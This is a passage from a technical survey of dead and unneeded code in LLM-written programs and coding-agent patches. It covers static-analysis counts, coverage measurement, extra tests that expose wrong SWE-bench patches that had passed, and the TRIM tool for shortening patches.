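| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.46% | 17.43% | 1,065 | 0.24 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.67% | 26.30% | 1,304 | 0.29 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.47% | 34.82% | 1,615 | 0.36 | 8.2 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.43% | 42.74% | 1,534 | 0.35 | 12.8 |

OpenCoder-8B had nearly five times as many findings per line as Claude Sonnet 4, but only about 1.6 times as many per program, because Sonnet 4 wrote three times as much code. Across all five models, those that passed more tests had fewer findings per line. This is weak evidence that better models write less dead code, since the sample is small and all the models are old by late 2026.

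The category also doesn't match any of the four kinds of dead code well. Its 22 rules include some against unused local variables, unused private methods and empty classes, but also style rules, such as those against nested conditional expressions or more than one `break` in a loop. Values that a program assigns and never reads come under a separate heading for assignments.

Unreachable code and constant conditions fall under two other headings, control-flow bugs and smells in conditional logic, which together contain roughly 130 to 400 findings per model. The headings also cover infinite loops, duplicate branches and `if` statements that could be merged, so these totals are an upper limit on the unreachable code and constant conditions that SonarQube reported.

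Empty classes alone account for about two fifths of the dead-code category for GPT-4o (531 findings) and OpenCoder-8B (661). Sabra and colleagues suggest that the models write them as placeholders and never fill them in. Another possible reason is that the prompts asked for code that compiles. Some tasks may mention classes that the benchmark does not supply, and the program would not compile without at least an empty definition of them.

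They attribute the whole category to models often lacking information about whether the rest of a project uses something. This could explain an unused method, but not an unused local variable, because any use of the variable would be in the same function.

The study doesn't show how much dead code there is in programs that pass their tests. Its figure for "issues per passing task" is 1.45 to 2.11, but the published numbers fit only if the findings in all 4,442 programs, including failed ones, are divided by the pass rate times 4,442. The pass rate comes from only two of the three task collections.

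### Sixty-five thousand Python programs

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) analysed far more programs and did separate the correct ones from the incorrect ones. It covered 65,663 Python solutions by 73 models to problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest-style problems, using the first of each model's ten samples for each problem. The analysis used SonarQube, Pylint (which looks for errors and bad style) and Radon (which measures size and complexity).

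The Pylint results don't include a separate count of dead code, but they set a rough upper limit on it. Pylint lists unused variables, unused imports and unreachable code as "warnings", along with many other questionable practices, so the number of dead-code findings of these types can't exceed the number of warnings.

Huang and colleagues give detailed figures for the best model from each of ten organisations. Six of the ten, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, averaged fewer than 0.1 warnings per correct solution on easy problems and fewer than 0.8 on hard ones, where the programs were about 27 to 44 lines long. So Pylint found little dead code in these six models' passing programs, but it can miss a lot of dead code. By default it ignores unused variables outside functions, and it would miss the overwritten `total` and the check for a negative length.

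The limit is less useful for the other four models. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B averaged 44 warnings per correct solution to a hard problem, or about 95 per 100 lines, so its code probably broke a formatting rule, such as one on indentation, almost everywhere.

Program length also distorts comparisons. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, Pylint's total findings rose from 5.19 per correct solution on easy problems to 13.87 on hard ones, but findings per 100 lines fell from 45.68 to 33.78. Correct programs were also longer on average than incorrect ones, perhaps because some of the incorrect programs were unfinished. A model can therefore have fewer findings because its programs are incomplete.

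Other large collections of warnings are even less useful for counting dead code. *Beyond Pass Rate* (Arefin, 2026) checked solutions by nine open models to 2,707 programming problems in 12 languages and found 141,376 warnings, mostly about statements that print or log something. Nearly half of the findings on coding conventions were about one line of C++, `using namespace std`. The paper lists no type of finding for unused code. The model with the best score for code structure, Stable-Code-Instruct-3B, had a mean correctness of only 0.7%.

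### What two readers found in 492 programs

People can recognise pointless steps that no tool has a rule for. In *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* (2025), two researchers read 492 Python programs, one from each of three small models (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGemma) for each of the 164 HumanEval+ tasks. These models are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o-mini first wrote an assessment of each program, which the researchers used as a starting point and checked.

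The annotators built up their fault categories from scratch while working through 40% of the programs together, then labelled the rest separately. Their agreement on the detailed labels was 0.735 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Four of their 19 labels look related to dead code:

| Label | Share of programs | Relation to dead code |
|---|---|---|
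| Unnecessary else | 17.48% | the keyword is superfluous, but the code under it is not |
| Redundant steps | 5.28% | the program repeats a step it needs, instead of keeping the result |
| Unnecessary conditional block | 3.05% | the program could return the condition itself |
| Unnecessary steps | 2.44% | the step does not affect the output |

Only the last label clearly describes dead code, and it applies to 12 programs. The most common label mostly concerns style. If a branch ends in a `return`, the `else` after it is unnecessary, but the program still needs the statements inside it. None of the 19 labels is for unreachable code. The researchers built their labels from what they saw, so they either found no unreachable code or put it under another label.

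These rates also don't describe passing programs, because 68.5% of the sampled programs had faults in their basic logic. Seven of the 12 programs with unnecessary steps came from CodeLlama, which had the fewest programs without any meaningful logic, and one came from CodeGemma, which had the most. This may be the same effect as in LiveCodeBench, since a program that barely attempts the task has little room for unnecessary steps.

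The researchers also surveyed 58 people, nearly all of whom used language models for coding, mostly commercial ones. Asked how often they saw each problem on a five-point scale, respondents rated unnecessary steps 3.03 and unnecessary `else` branches 2.29, although the `else` branches were more common in the sample. The 2.44% from these three models may therefore be a poor guide to other models, but the survey recorded people's impressions and did not measure how often the problems occurred.

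### Comparison with human code

None of these counts includes a human comparison, so they can't show whether models write more dead code than people do. In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) compared the length and complexity of generated and human programs, but not their dead code. They gave six models 1,651 contest problems to solve in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, kept only the solutions that passed every test, and compared these with human solutions to the same problem.

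For each problem, let $g$ be the average length of the correct generated programs and $h$ that of the human ones. If the generated programs are shorter, the score is

$$1 - e^{-(g-h)^2/h}$$

and if they are longer, the score has the same size but is negative. Zero means equal length. The average score for length was 0.31 on the easiest problems. For a human solution of 20 lines, a score of 0.31 corresponds to a generated program that is about three lines shorter. The researchers calculated a score for cyclomatic complexity in the same way.

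Generated programs were generally shorter and simpler than human ones in every language except Python, and the difference was largest in Rust. In Python, most models wrote programs at least as complex as the human ones. The gap looks much bigger on the hardest problems, where the average score for length was 0.66, but most models solved so few of these that the average is unreliable.

This result counts against the idea that generated code is always bloated. It doesn't show that generated code is free of dead code, since even a short program can contain an unreachable branch. The human programs used for comparison may also contain dead code. They come from CodeNet, a collection of programming contest submissions, and Chen and colleagues report that more than 45.3% of the Java code in CodeNet contains dead code. Nogueira and colleagues removed wrong solutions and extremely complex ones, but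 did not filter for dead code.

The 45.3% figure and the 0.22 to 0.36 findings per program in Sonar's study come from different tasks, analysers and rules, so comparing them can't show whether models write cleaner Java than people. A fair comparison would run the same analyser on human and generated solutions to the same problems. Even then, the result could depend on the analyser. Nogueira and colleagues left code smells out of their benchmark partly because analysers can disagree even about programs in the same language.

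### Training a model to find dead code

Since fixed rules miss so many always-false conditions, Chen and colleagues trained language models to look for dead code instead. DCE-LLM works in two stages. First, CodeBERT, a small model, reads the whole program and classifies it as normal, containing unused code or containing unreachable code. If the program looks suspicious, the system searches for the lines responsible by removing them one at a time and running the classifier again. The score of line $i$ is

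$$a_i = \max\big(f(C) - f(C_{-i}),\, 0\big)$$

where $f(C)$ is the probability of dead code that the classifier gives for the full program, and $f(C_{-i})$ is the probability without that line. Suppose the classifier gives `average(xs)` a 90% probability of containing unused code, and 20% once statement 5 is gone. Statement 5 then scores 0.7. Removing a useful line should not lower the probability, so such a line should score about zero. For a condition, the system hides the text of the condition instead of deleting the line, because a deletion would change the rest of the program too much.

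In the second stage, the lines with at least half the top score go to a larger model, a version of Qwen2-7B fine-tuned for this task. It labels the code as dead or not, gives a reason and writes a corrected program.

The researchers measured success with F1, which combines precision (the share of reports that are right) and recall (the share of real cases found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

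| System | F1, unused code | F1, unreachable code |
|---|---|---|
| DCE-LLM | 94.02% | 96.65% |
| CodeBERT stage alone | 93.45% | 96.60% |
| GPT-4o | 40.98% | 64.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-coder-32B | 19.97% | 77.60% |

DCE-LLM beat GPT-4o by 53 percentage points on unused code and 33 on unreachable code. GPT-4o found 83% of the unreachable cases, but nearly half of its reports were wrong. Qwen-2.5-coder-32B did better than GPT-4o on unreachable code, coming within 19 points of DCE-LLM. DCE-LLM's small classifier did almost all of the detection, so its larger model mainly contributed the explanations and repairs.

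The test programs were CodeNet submissions in Python and Java, and the researchers used reports from Vulture and IntelliJ IDEA as the correct answers for unused code. The 94.02% therefore measures agreement with those two tools, including any false alarms, and a system would lose points for finding unused code that they missed.

For unreachable code, the researchers inserted blocks of random code behind always-false conditions. They used 32 of their 62 patterns for training and the other 30 for testing, so the classifier could not succeed by memorising the conditions. But a random block may look out of place in a program about something else, and the classifier could have learned to detect that. A guard such as `if n < 0: return None`, which a model writes as part of its own solution, fits in much better.

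Chen and colleagues did not test DCE-LLM on programs that models had written unprompted, so it is unknown whether the result carries over to them. The closest test used 275 programs in Go, a language that was not in the training data. DCE-LLM still scored about 90% on unused code and 91% on unreachable code, though the unreachable code had again been inserted.

Even if the system detected natural dead code equally well, its reports would be less reliable where such code is rare. About one in eight test programs contained unreachable code, and the published precision and recall imply about six false alarms among the other 1,650 or so. If only 1% of 10,000 generated programs contained unreachable code, the same error rates would mean finding 96 of the 100 real cases and raising about 36 false alarms. Precision would drop from 97% to 73%.

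## What running the programs shows: coverage and added tests

Researchers have to run a test suite and record its coverage to find out which statements it executes. Some have also written extra tests for programs that had already passed and counted how many programs then failed.

### How tools record coverage

In Python, a coverage tool can have the interpreter call one of the tool's functions each time execution reaches a new line, and the tool records the line number. To measure branches, Coverage.py also stores the previous line number and records each jump as a pair of line numbers. For a compiled language such as Go, the tool inserts counters into the source code before compiling it.

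The recording for `average(xs)`, the ten-statement example from the first section, contains the jump from statement 6 to 8 but not from 6 to 7. All three tests take the same path, so the second and third add nothing to the coverage.

Coverage tools record different units in different languages. For SWE-ABS, Yu and colleagues used tools that record lines in Python, ranges of lines in Go, statements in JavaScript and character positions in TypeScript, then converted the results to lines.

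A test that fails because its expected answer is wrong can still add to coverage, as Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*. They had four models write 14,320 tests for complex Java functions, and 19.7% of the tests did not compile or run successfully.

### Coverage of the reference and coverage of the candidate

Every coverage figure belongs to a particular program. Benchmark authors usually report it for the reference solution, which exists before any model attempts the task. On the same tests, a candidate program can have much lower coverage. Suppose this is the reference solution for the averaging task:

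```python
def average(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

The three tests cover all of the reference, which has no conditions and therefore no branches. On the ten-statement candidate, the same tests cover 70% of the lines and 50% of the branches. Nothing in the reference would lead the benchmark's author to test a list of more than 1,000 numbers, because only the candidate treats long lists differently.

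Tests often don't fully cover the reference patch either. In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the original tests for 211 SWE-bench Verified tasks ran, on average, 40.8% of the lines and 41.7% of the branches in the code around the reference patch. These tasks had known gaps in their tests, so average coverage across the whole benchmark is probably higher.

Change coverage is another measure based on the reference, although the name might suggest the model's own changes. Mündler and colleagues used it in 2024 for SWT-Bench, a benchmark in which the model writes a test that reproduces a reported bug, not a patch that fixes it. Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026), in *MULTI-SWT-BENCH*, apply the same measure to eight programming languages. It is the share of lines in the reference patch that the model's tests execute:

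$$\text{change coverage} = \frac{r + a}{R + A}$$

Here $R$ is the number of lines in the old program that the reference patch removes or modifies, and $A$ is the number of lines in the new program that it adds or modifies. Both count only lines that the project's existing tests or the reference tests execute. The model's tests execute $r$ of the $R$ lines and $a$ of the $A$ lines.

Suppose a reference patch removes two lines and adds four, and no test ever runs one of the added lines. Change coverage excludes that line and counts the other five. If the model's tests run one of the removed lines and two of the added ones, change coverage is 3 out of 5, or 60%. An unreachable line in the reference patch would be excluded in the same way, so change coverage can't reveal dead code there, and it doesn't measure candidate programs.

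The best system that Kusama and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5 in the coding agent Claude Code, reproduced the bug in 65.29% of tasks. Its change coverage averaged 50.87% across all tasks. The average was 58.93% when it succeeded, so a test can reproduce a bug while skipping much of the code that fixes it. Failed attempts still averaged 37.35%, which shows that a test can run a good deal of that code without reproducing the bug.

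### Ten inputs per task on LiveCodeBench

He, Sharma and David (2026) measured the coverage of candidate programs in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*. Their method estimates whether a program is correct without a reference solution. It has a model write ten programs for the same task, runs them all on the same ten inputs, and measures how much the outputs disagree. They measured coverage because the method works better if the inputs reach most of the code.

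| Model | Tasks solved on first attempt | Lines executed | Branches executed | Runs that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 30.8% | 93.7% | 88.8% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.2% | 93.7% | 88.9% | 21.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 60.5% | 91.9% | 87.4% | 26.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.7% | 91.7% | 87.9% | 20.1% |

So ten inputs left about 6% to 8% of the lines and 11% to 13% of the branches unexecuted. The unexecuted lines include any unreachable ones, so unreachable lines made up at most about 8% of the lines on average. The true share is probably lower, since ten inputs will also miss some code that other inputs would reach. If one input in ten reaches a branch, ten independent inputs have about a 35% chance of missing it, by the formula in the section on pass/fail tests.

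These figures don't show how much code the benchmark's own tests don't execute, because He et al. randomly altered the benchmark's test inputs, keeping their type and structure. For 10% to 15% of the altered inputs, every program for the task crashed. This happened even with Claude Opus 4.5, which solves most of the tasks, so many of those inputs probably broke the task's rules. An invalid input can raise coverage by triggering a guard that no valid input reaches, or lower it by ending the run early.

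The figures also include failing programs, because all ten samples count. The paper has no separate figure for passing programs, but its data give a rough lower limit if passing and failing programs are about equally long. In the worst case, every unexecuted line belongs to a passing program. For Claude Opus 4.5, the unexecuted 8.3% of lines would then all fall in the 82.7% of programs that pass. That is 10% of the lines in those programs (8.3 divided by 82.7), so their line coverage would be at least 90%. The same calculation gives at least 85% for branches. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, which fails far more often, the limit for lines is only about 80%.

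### Adding tests to solutions that had passed

To find out whether unexecuted code is wrong, researchers add tests and run the passing programs again. In 2023, Liu and colleagues did this with EvalPlus, which produced HumanEval+ by giving HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. Li and colleagues put the resulting fall in pass rates at 15% to 20%. In 2024, Aleithan and colleagues classified one tool's passing SWE-bench patches by hand in *SWE-Bench+*. The models in both studies are long out of date, but later researchers have developed the idea further.

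The simplest source of extra tests is the project itself. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took 877 passing patches from three tools (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands) and ran all of the relevant project's test files on each one. They left out tests with unstable results and failures that concerned only coding style. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed.

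They then built PatchDiff, which looks for differences between a candidate patch and the reference patch. It picks functions that lead to the changed code and that the developers' tests call directly. It then gives GPT-4o mini both patches with the surrounding code and prompts it to write a test that one patch passes and the other fails. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both patches and keeps it only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once. It found a difference for 260 patches, or 29.6%.

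SWE-ABS, the method of Yu and colleagues, builds tests from the reference patch without using the candidates. GPT-5 first writes a set of tests from the issue and the reference patch. The system then lists the lines that affect the patched code or depend on it, and prompts the model to write tests for any that have not run yet. In the last stage, the model writes faulty versions of the reference patch that still pass, then writes tests that catch them. All the listed lines come from the reference version, so the coverage stage does not target branches that exist only in a candidate.

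Li and colleagues also use faulty versions of the reference patch, which they call variants. (Their tool is called PROBE but is unrelated to the benchmark of that name in the previous section.) Some variants come from 32 fixed rules, such as replacing a condition with "false", and a language model writes the rest. When a variant passes the original tests, the model writes a new test to catch it.

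| Added tests | Systems | Passing patches | Failed an added test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, all project tests | 3 | 877 | 68 | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, PatchDiff | 3 | 877 | 260 (differed from the reference) | 29.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-ABS | 30 | 11,041 | 2,184 | 19.8% |
| Li and colleagues, variants | 10 | about 3,850 | 329 | 8.5% |

All of these patches are for SWE-bench Verified, and most come from agents released in 2025. The shares depend heavily on which tests are added. The leading agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, lost 16.6 percentage points when retested with SWE-ABS but only 6.4 with the variant method.

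Different methods also catch different patches. Li and colleagues ran UTBoost, an earlier test generator, on the same ten agents. It rejected 129 patches and their own method rejected 329. Only 14 patches were on both lists, so each method probably misses many faults.

### Do the added tests reject valid solutions?

An issue often leaves details unspecified, and a correct patch may handle them differently from the reference patch. A test modelled on the reference could then reject a valid patch. This is a serious objection to the 29.6% figure, because PatchDiff only detects differences.

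To check, Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 differing patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four right, and could not decide on the other 51. In one undecided case, the issue was an error when saving a figure in the plotting library Matplotlib. The candidate patch removed the figure's drawing surface before saving and left it empty after loading. With the reference patch, the drawing surface was still available after loading, but the issue did not mention this.

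If the same share of all 260 patches is wrong, about 74 of them are. Another 23 patches had failed the project's own tests without PatchDiff finding a difference. The total of 97 is about 11% of the 877 passing patches. This estimate is probably low because it counts the undecided patches as correct.

The objection also applies to SWE-ABS. Yu and colleagues read the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks with tests that were too specific to the reference patch. In one task, the issue was a crash when the testing tool pytest displayed certain values. The reference patch shortened the displayed text to 42 characters, and the new tests required this limit although the issue did not. Yu and colleagues corrected such tests before computing the 19.8%. If they had dropped all 53 tasks instead, the added tests would still have rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2%.

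Li and colleagues tried to remove such tests automatically. They rewrote the reference patch in ways that don't change its behaviour, for instance by renaming variables or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and discarded any test that the rewritten patch failed. A language model also screened the tests for details specific to the reference. Together, the checks cut 1,316 candidate tests to 1,014. Li and colleagues then inspected 66 of the rejected patches. The paper describes all 66 as invalid in one place but mentions one ambiguous case in another.

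Some added tests reject valid solutions, but the checks suggest that this explains only a small part of the drop. But the researchers were checking their own tests, and an outside reviewer might have been less certain. The 7.8% from the projects' own tests is least open to this objection, because the developers wrote those tests for their own use and not to catch generated patches.

### Code that never ran and code that ran unchecked

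An added test may expose a fault by running code that the original tests never reached, or by running code they did reach with a different input or a stricter check. Only the first case involves unexecuted code, so the shares in the table overstate its role.

Wang and colleagues describe a fault in unexecuted code. A patch for SymPy, a mathematics library, added a handler for an error type called `SympifyError` without first defining that name. Python looks up the name only when an error reaches the handler, and none of the original tests caused such an error, so the patch passed even though the handler would crash.

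That patch is one of the 22 that they judged wrong. They attribute the faults in two of the 22, including this one, to branches that the tests did not cover. They don't say whether the same is true of the other 20, so two is a minimum.

By contrast, code can run in every test and still contain a fault that line and branch coverage can't reveal. One Django task was to change how the web framework passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so the reference patch converts it. Yu and colleagues found 25 passing patches that left out the conversion. The original tests ran the faulty line but used only text passwords, and a password given as a number exposed the mistake.

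Some patches break code outside the patch, and tests can miss this even when they run every line of the patch. In another Django task, the developers changed how the function `escape` formats text and also updated `urlize`, which processes that text afterwards. TRAE's patch changed only `escape`. The tests checked the output of `escape` but never ran the affected path through `urlize`.

To estimate roughly how common each problem is, Li and colleagues examined 77 tasks in which a faulty variant had passed and sorted them by why it passed.

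| Why the faulty variant passed | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tests tried too few inputs | 43 | 55.8% |
| The tests skipped a path that the patch changes | 15 | 19.5% |
| The tests checked the result too loosely | 13 | 16.9% |
| The tests lacked a relevant setting or condition | 6 | 7.8% |

Only the 15 tasks with skipped paths clearly involve unexecuted code, though some of the 43 may too. In one of the 43, the tests tried only one setting for an encrypted database connection, so any code specific to the other settings would not have run. The researchers' tool introduced these faults on purpose, so the proportions may differ for the mistakes that coding agents make.

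SWE-ABS provides another estimate, because Yu and colleagues measured the effect of adding each stage:

| Tests added | Tasks in which a passing patch now fails | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 190 | 10.34 points |
| Plus tests for lines that had not run | 198 | 11.30 points |
| Plus tests against faulty versions | 251 | 14.56 points |

Tests aimed at unexecuted lines lowered scores by about one further point, while tests aimed at faulty versions lowered them by more than three. But the first set of added tests already covered corner cases, and some of its 10.34-point drop may come from code that the original tests never ran, so unexecuted code may account for more than the one point.

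Wang and colleagues also tried CoverUp, a tool that uses a language model to write tests that raise coverage. It produced tests for 40 of 133 patches, but none of those tests distinguished a patch from the reference. PatchDiff found a difference for 56 of the 133. The comparison is a little unfair to CoverUp, which had trouble setting up several of the projects and did not see their existing tests. Still, the result fits the other evidence that running more code is not enough to find these faults.

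Most of the newly discovered faults are therefore probably in code that did run. Perhaps a tenth to a fifth are in unexecuted branches, judging by the two hand-checked samples (two of 22 and 15 of 77). Neither sample was designed to measure this, so the true share could be well outside that range.

Some of the extra code that models write, including unrequested guards, evidently runs and makes the program behave worse. Of the 77 differing patches that Wang and colleagues examined, 21 differed because the candidate changed something the reference did not. In 13 of these, the candidate handled additional situations, for example with an extra safety check. Faulty additions accounted for eight of the 22 wrong patches.

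### What untested branches do to a score

An unexecuted branch makes a score too high only if some valid input reaches the branch and it then does the wrong thing. These two versions of the averaging function each keep one of the unexecuted statements from the ten-statement example:

```python
def average_a(xs):
    total = sum(xs)
    n = len(xs)
    if n < 0:
        return None
    return total / n

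def average_b(xs):
    total = sum(xs)
    n = len(xs)
    if n > 1000:
        return total // n
    return total / n
```

`average_a` and `average_b` both pass, and the tests cover four of the five statements in each. But `average_a` is correct for every valid list, while `average_b` is wrong for some long lists, so only `average_a` should pass. Low coverage is therefore a reason to look at a program, but it does not show that the program's score is wrong.

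If a share $s$ of all tasks counts as solved, and a share $w$ of those solutions is actually wrong, the score is too high by

$$s \times w.$$

For the three tools that Wang and colleagues studied, $s$ averages 58.5% and $w$ is about 11%, so the scores are about 6.4 percentage points too high. If a tenth to a fifth of the wrong patches fail because of untested branches, those branches account for roughly 0.6 to 1.3 of the 6.4 points. The amount of unreachable code in the patches does not affect this overestimate.

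The error can be far larger when the tests don't check the requested change. Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, asked three models to reproduce 212 small changes to C projects. For FFmpeg, which processes audio and video, they could run the test suite on 56 of GPT-4o's 75 patches, and all 56 passed. They reviewed the patches by hand and judged only ten of the 75 correct, so at least 46 of the 56 passing patches were wrong. In eight of the 75 cases, the model had changed nothing. Chong and colleagues explain that developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it. SWE-bench avoids this problem with its repair tests.

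More tasks have gaps in their tests than the number of wrong patches might suggest. Li and colleagues produced at least one faulty variant that passed the original tests for 385 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 77%. The fixed rules succeeded for only 50 tasks. The language model succeeded for 380, but it could see the tests and was told to write faulty code that would still pass them. The 77% is therefore the share of tasks where deliberate attempts got faulty code past the tests, and agents do this by accident much less often. Someone could also hide harmful code in an untested branch.

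### Changes in the rankings

Under SWE-ABS, the 30 agents' scores fell by between 10.6 and 18.4 points, and because the drops were unequal, the ranking changed too. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code dropped from first place to fifth, and live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview moved up from second to first. An older version of TRAE fell from 7th to 18th, and OpenHands with GPT-5 rose from 20th to 11th.

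All 30 agents changed position under SWE-ABS, but their original scores were all between 70.4% and 78.8%, so a small change in score could move an agent several places. UTBoost lowered the same agents' scores by an average of only 0.7 points, and 24 of them still changed position. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, is a better measure of how much the order changed. Between the old and new rankings, it was 0.98 for UTBoost and 0.82 for SWE-ABS. The order therefore stayed broadly similar under SWE-ABS, but it was not reliable enough to separate neighbouring agents.

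The other methods changed the order less. The two leading agents remained tied for first under Li and colleagues' tests, while Atlassian's Rovo Dev fell from joint fifth to eighth and Warp rose from eighth to joint fifth. The three tools in the PatchDiff study kept their order even when Wang and colleagues excluded every patch that differed from the reference, but LearnByInteract's lead over OpenHands shrank from 7.2 points to 2.2.

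### What the added tests still miss

The tests that Li and colleagues added raised coverage around the reference patch in the 211 tasks by about ten points, to only 51.6% of lines and 51.2% of branches. These figures exclude code that only the candidates contain.

Tests written by language models also tend to miss the inputs that would reach a guard. Shi and colleagues found that the tests in their Java study included an empty value in only 38.8% of the cases where one was relevant, a null value (Java's marker for a missing object) in 34.8%, and a negative number in 23.8%. Average coverage was above 93% for true/false inputs.

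They also altered the functions' exception handlers and default cases to see whether the tests would detect the change. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tests scored 0.100 for exception handlers and 0.312 for default cases. Unneeded guards and fallbacks are often exception handlers or default cases, so they can easily remain unexecuted even after a model has written extra tests.

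## What can be deleted without failing a test

The most direct way to find out whether a program needs a piece of code is to delete it and rerun the tests. If every test still passes, the piece is removable code, whether or not the tests ever ran it. *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that does this to patches from coding agents. The paper calls the unneeded lines "CodeSlop".

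### The shortest patch that still works

Let $P$ be the agent's patch, and let $P^*$ be the shortest patch that one can get from $P$ by deletion and that still does the task correctly. The amount of unneeded code in $P$ is

$$\text{length}(P) - \text{length}(P^*)$$

where the length is the number of lines that a patch adds or deletes. If a patch consists of the ten-statement body of `average(xs)`, the shortest version keeps only statements 3, 4 and 10, so seven lines are unneeded. The one-line solution `return sum(xs) / len(xs)` is shorter still, but it doesn't count because deletion alone cannot produce it.

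For a real patch, one can only approximate $P^*$. Each change can be kept or removed, so a patch with $n$ changes has $2^n$ possible versions, or about a million for 20 changes. Testing one Linux kernel patch takes about 30 minutes, so testing a million versions in turn would take about 60 years. Passing the tests also doesn't prove that a version is correct, and benchmark tests are often weak.

TRIM therefore aims for a patch that passes the available tests and is "one-minimal", which means removing any single piece would make a test fail. Such a patch can still contain pieces that could be deleted together without failing a test. In `average(xs)`, the guards are three pairs of statements (1 and 2, 6 and 7, 8 and 9), and deleting only half of a pair leaves a file that Python won't run. A tool that deletes one statement at a time would remove statement 5 and stop with nine left. A tool that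 deletes each pair as a unit would remove all seven removable statements.

### How TRIM shortens a patch

A coding agent usually edits some files, runs the tests, and edits again if they fail. TRIM replays the record of this work and keeps only the edits that survive in the final patch. It then makes three passes, each with smaller groups of edits:

1. all the edits between one test run and the next
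2. all the remaining edits to one file
3. single edits.

In each pass, TRIM starts with the last group of edits and works backwards. It removes a group and runs the tests. If the tests pass and the patch is shorter, TRIM leaves the group out. Otherwise, it puts the group back. TRIM repeats the pass until it can't remove any more groups, because removing one sometimes makes another removable. Starting with large groups saves time because TRIM can remove many edits with one test run.

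In one example, the agent SWE-agent repaired a memory leak in the Linux kernel. The tests passed only after its third round of editing and testing. The final patch changed 21 lines in five places. TRIM removed everything from the first two rounds and two of the three edits from the third. The remaining edit changed three lines and was identical to the developers' fix.

TRIM cannot remove part of an edit, so it will miss dead code inside an edit that the patch needs. If an agent wrote all of `average(xs)` in a single edit, TRIM would find nothing to remove. Its results therefore depend on how the agent divided its work into edits.

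### Delta debugging

The standard method for this kind of search is delta debugging, which Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000) used in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* to shrink inputs that crash a program. One input, a C program that crashed a compiler, shrank from 755 characters to 77 and still caused the crash.

The algorithm splits the input in half and tests each half. If either half causes the crash, it continues with that half. If neither does, it splits the input into smaller pieces, then tests each piece alone and the input with only that piece removed. It stops when removing any one piece would prevent the crash. For $n$ pieces, this takes at most $n^2 + 3n$ tests, or 460 for 20 pieces. If a single piece causes the crash alone, it takes at most $2\log_2 n$ tests, or eight for 20 pieces.

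Delta debugging can also shrink a patch if the goal is to keep the tests passing instead of reproducing the crash. Mathai and colleagues compared this method with TRIM on patches from CrashFixer, an agent for kernel bugs. Delta debugging removed 31.5% of the changed lines and TRIM removed 32.9%, a difference small enough to be chance. But TRIM's use of the record of the agent's work cut the number of test runs from about 5,200 to about 2,600, which saves some 1,300 hours at 30 minutes per run. For a single bug, delta debugging took at most 43 runs and TRIM at most 16.

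### How much TRIM removed

The main experiment used Live-kBench, a benchmark of 534 recent Linux kernel bugs. Four agents, running models such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, repaired 433 bugs between them. Mathai and colleagues excluded 140 bugs whose patches made only a single edit, which left 293. Including the single-edit patches would have lowered the percentages below.

| Agent | Lines removed in the first pass | Lines removed in all passes | Fixes equivalent to the developers', before and after |
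|---|---|---|---|
| CrashFixer | 16.4% | 32.9% | 120, 125 |
| SWE-agent | 5.6% | 17.9% | 123, 122 |
| OpenHands | 13.3% | 26.6% | 115, 109 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 17.4% | 26.0% | 107, 105 |

The last column converts the published percentages into numbers of bugs out of 534. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged by a majority of nine votes whether each patch was equivalent to the developers' fix. The number of equivalent fixes rose by five for CrashFixer and fell by between one and six for the others, so deletion rarely made a correct fix incorrect.

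Comparing patches with the human fix after deletion is only a partial check on the damage. During deletion, the only test was whether a script that had originally crashed the kernel still did so. This is a weak test. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, reports that the best agent stopped 74% of the crashes, but only about 20% of its patches were equivalent to the human fix. If a patch was not equivalent before deletion, the comparison can't show whether deletion made it worse.

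Mathai and colleagues also had mini-SWE-agent shorten the patches, using Gemini 3 Flash, and the results were much worse. Between 3.8% and 44.9% of the attempts were invalid, depending on which agent had written the patch and what the prompt contained. Some brought the bug back, some changed the wrong files and some made the patch longer. When the prompt contained only the final patch, few attempts were invalid, but mini-SWE-agent removed at most 5.5% of the lines. When the prompt contained only the record of edits, it removed 10.5% to 13.4%, but at least a quarter of the attempts were invalid. Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested only on CrashFixer's patches, removed 8.9% to 9.9%.

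The second experiment used 333 successful SWE-agent runs with Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Verified. Here TRIM checked each deletion with the tests that the agent had written and run. It removed 63.5% of all changed lines, but most of these were in scratch scripts and build or configuration files. In files that existed before the patch, it removed 20.0%. The benchmark's hidden tests then passed for 327 of 330 patches.

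The 20% is an average over very different patches. TRIM left 237 of the 327 patches unchanged, so all the removable lines it found were in the other 90. Eighteen patches became identical to the developers' fix. In one of these, the agent had changed five places in three files, but only one line needed to change.

### Leftovers of the agent's search

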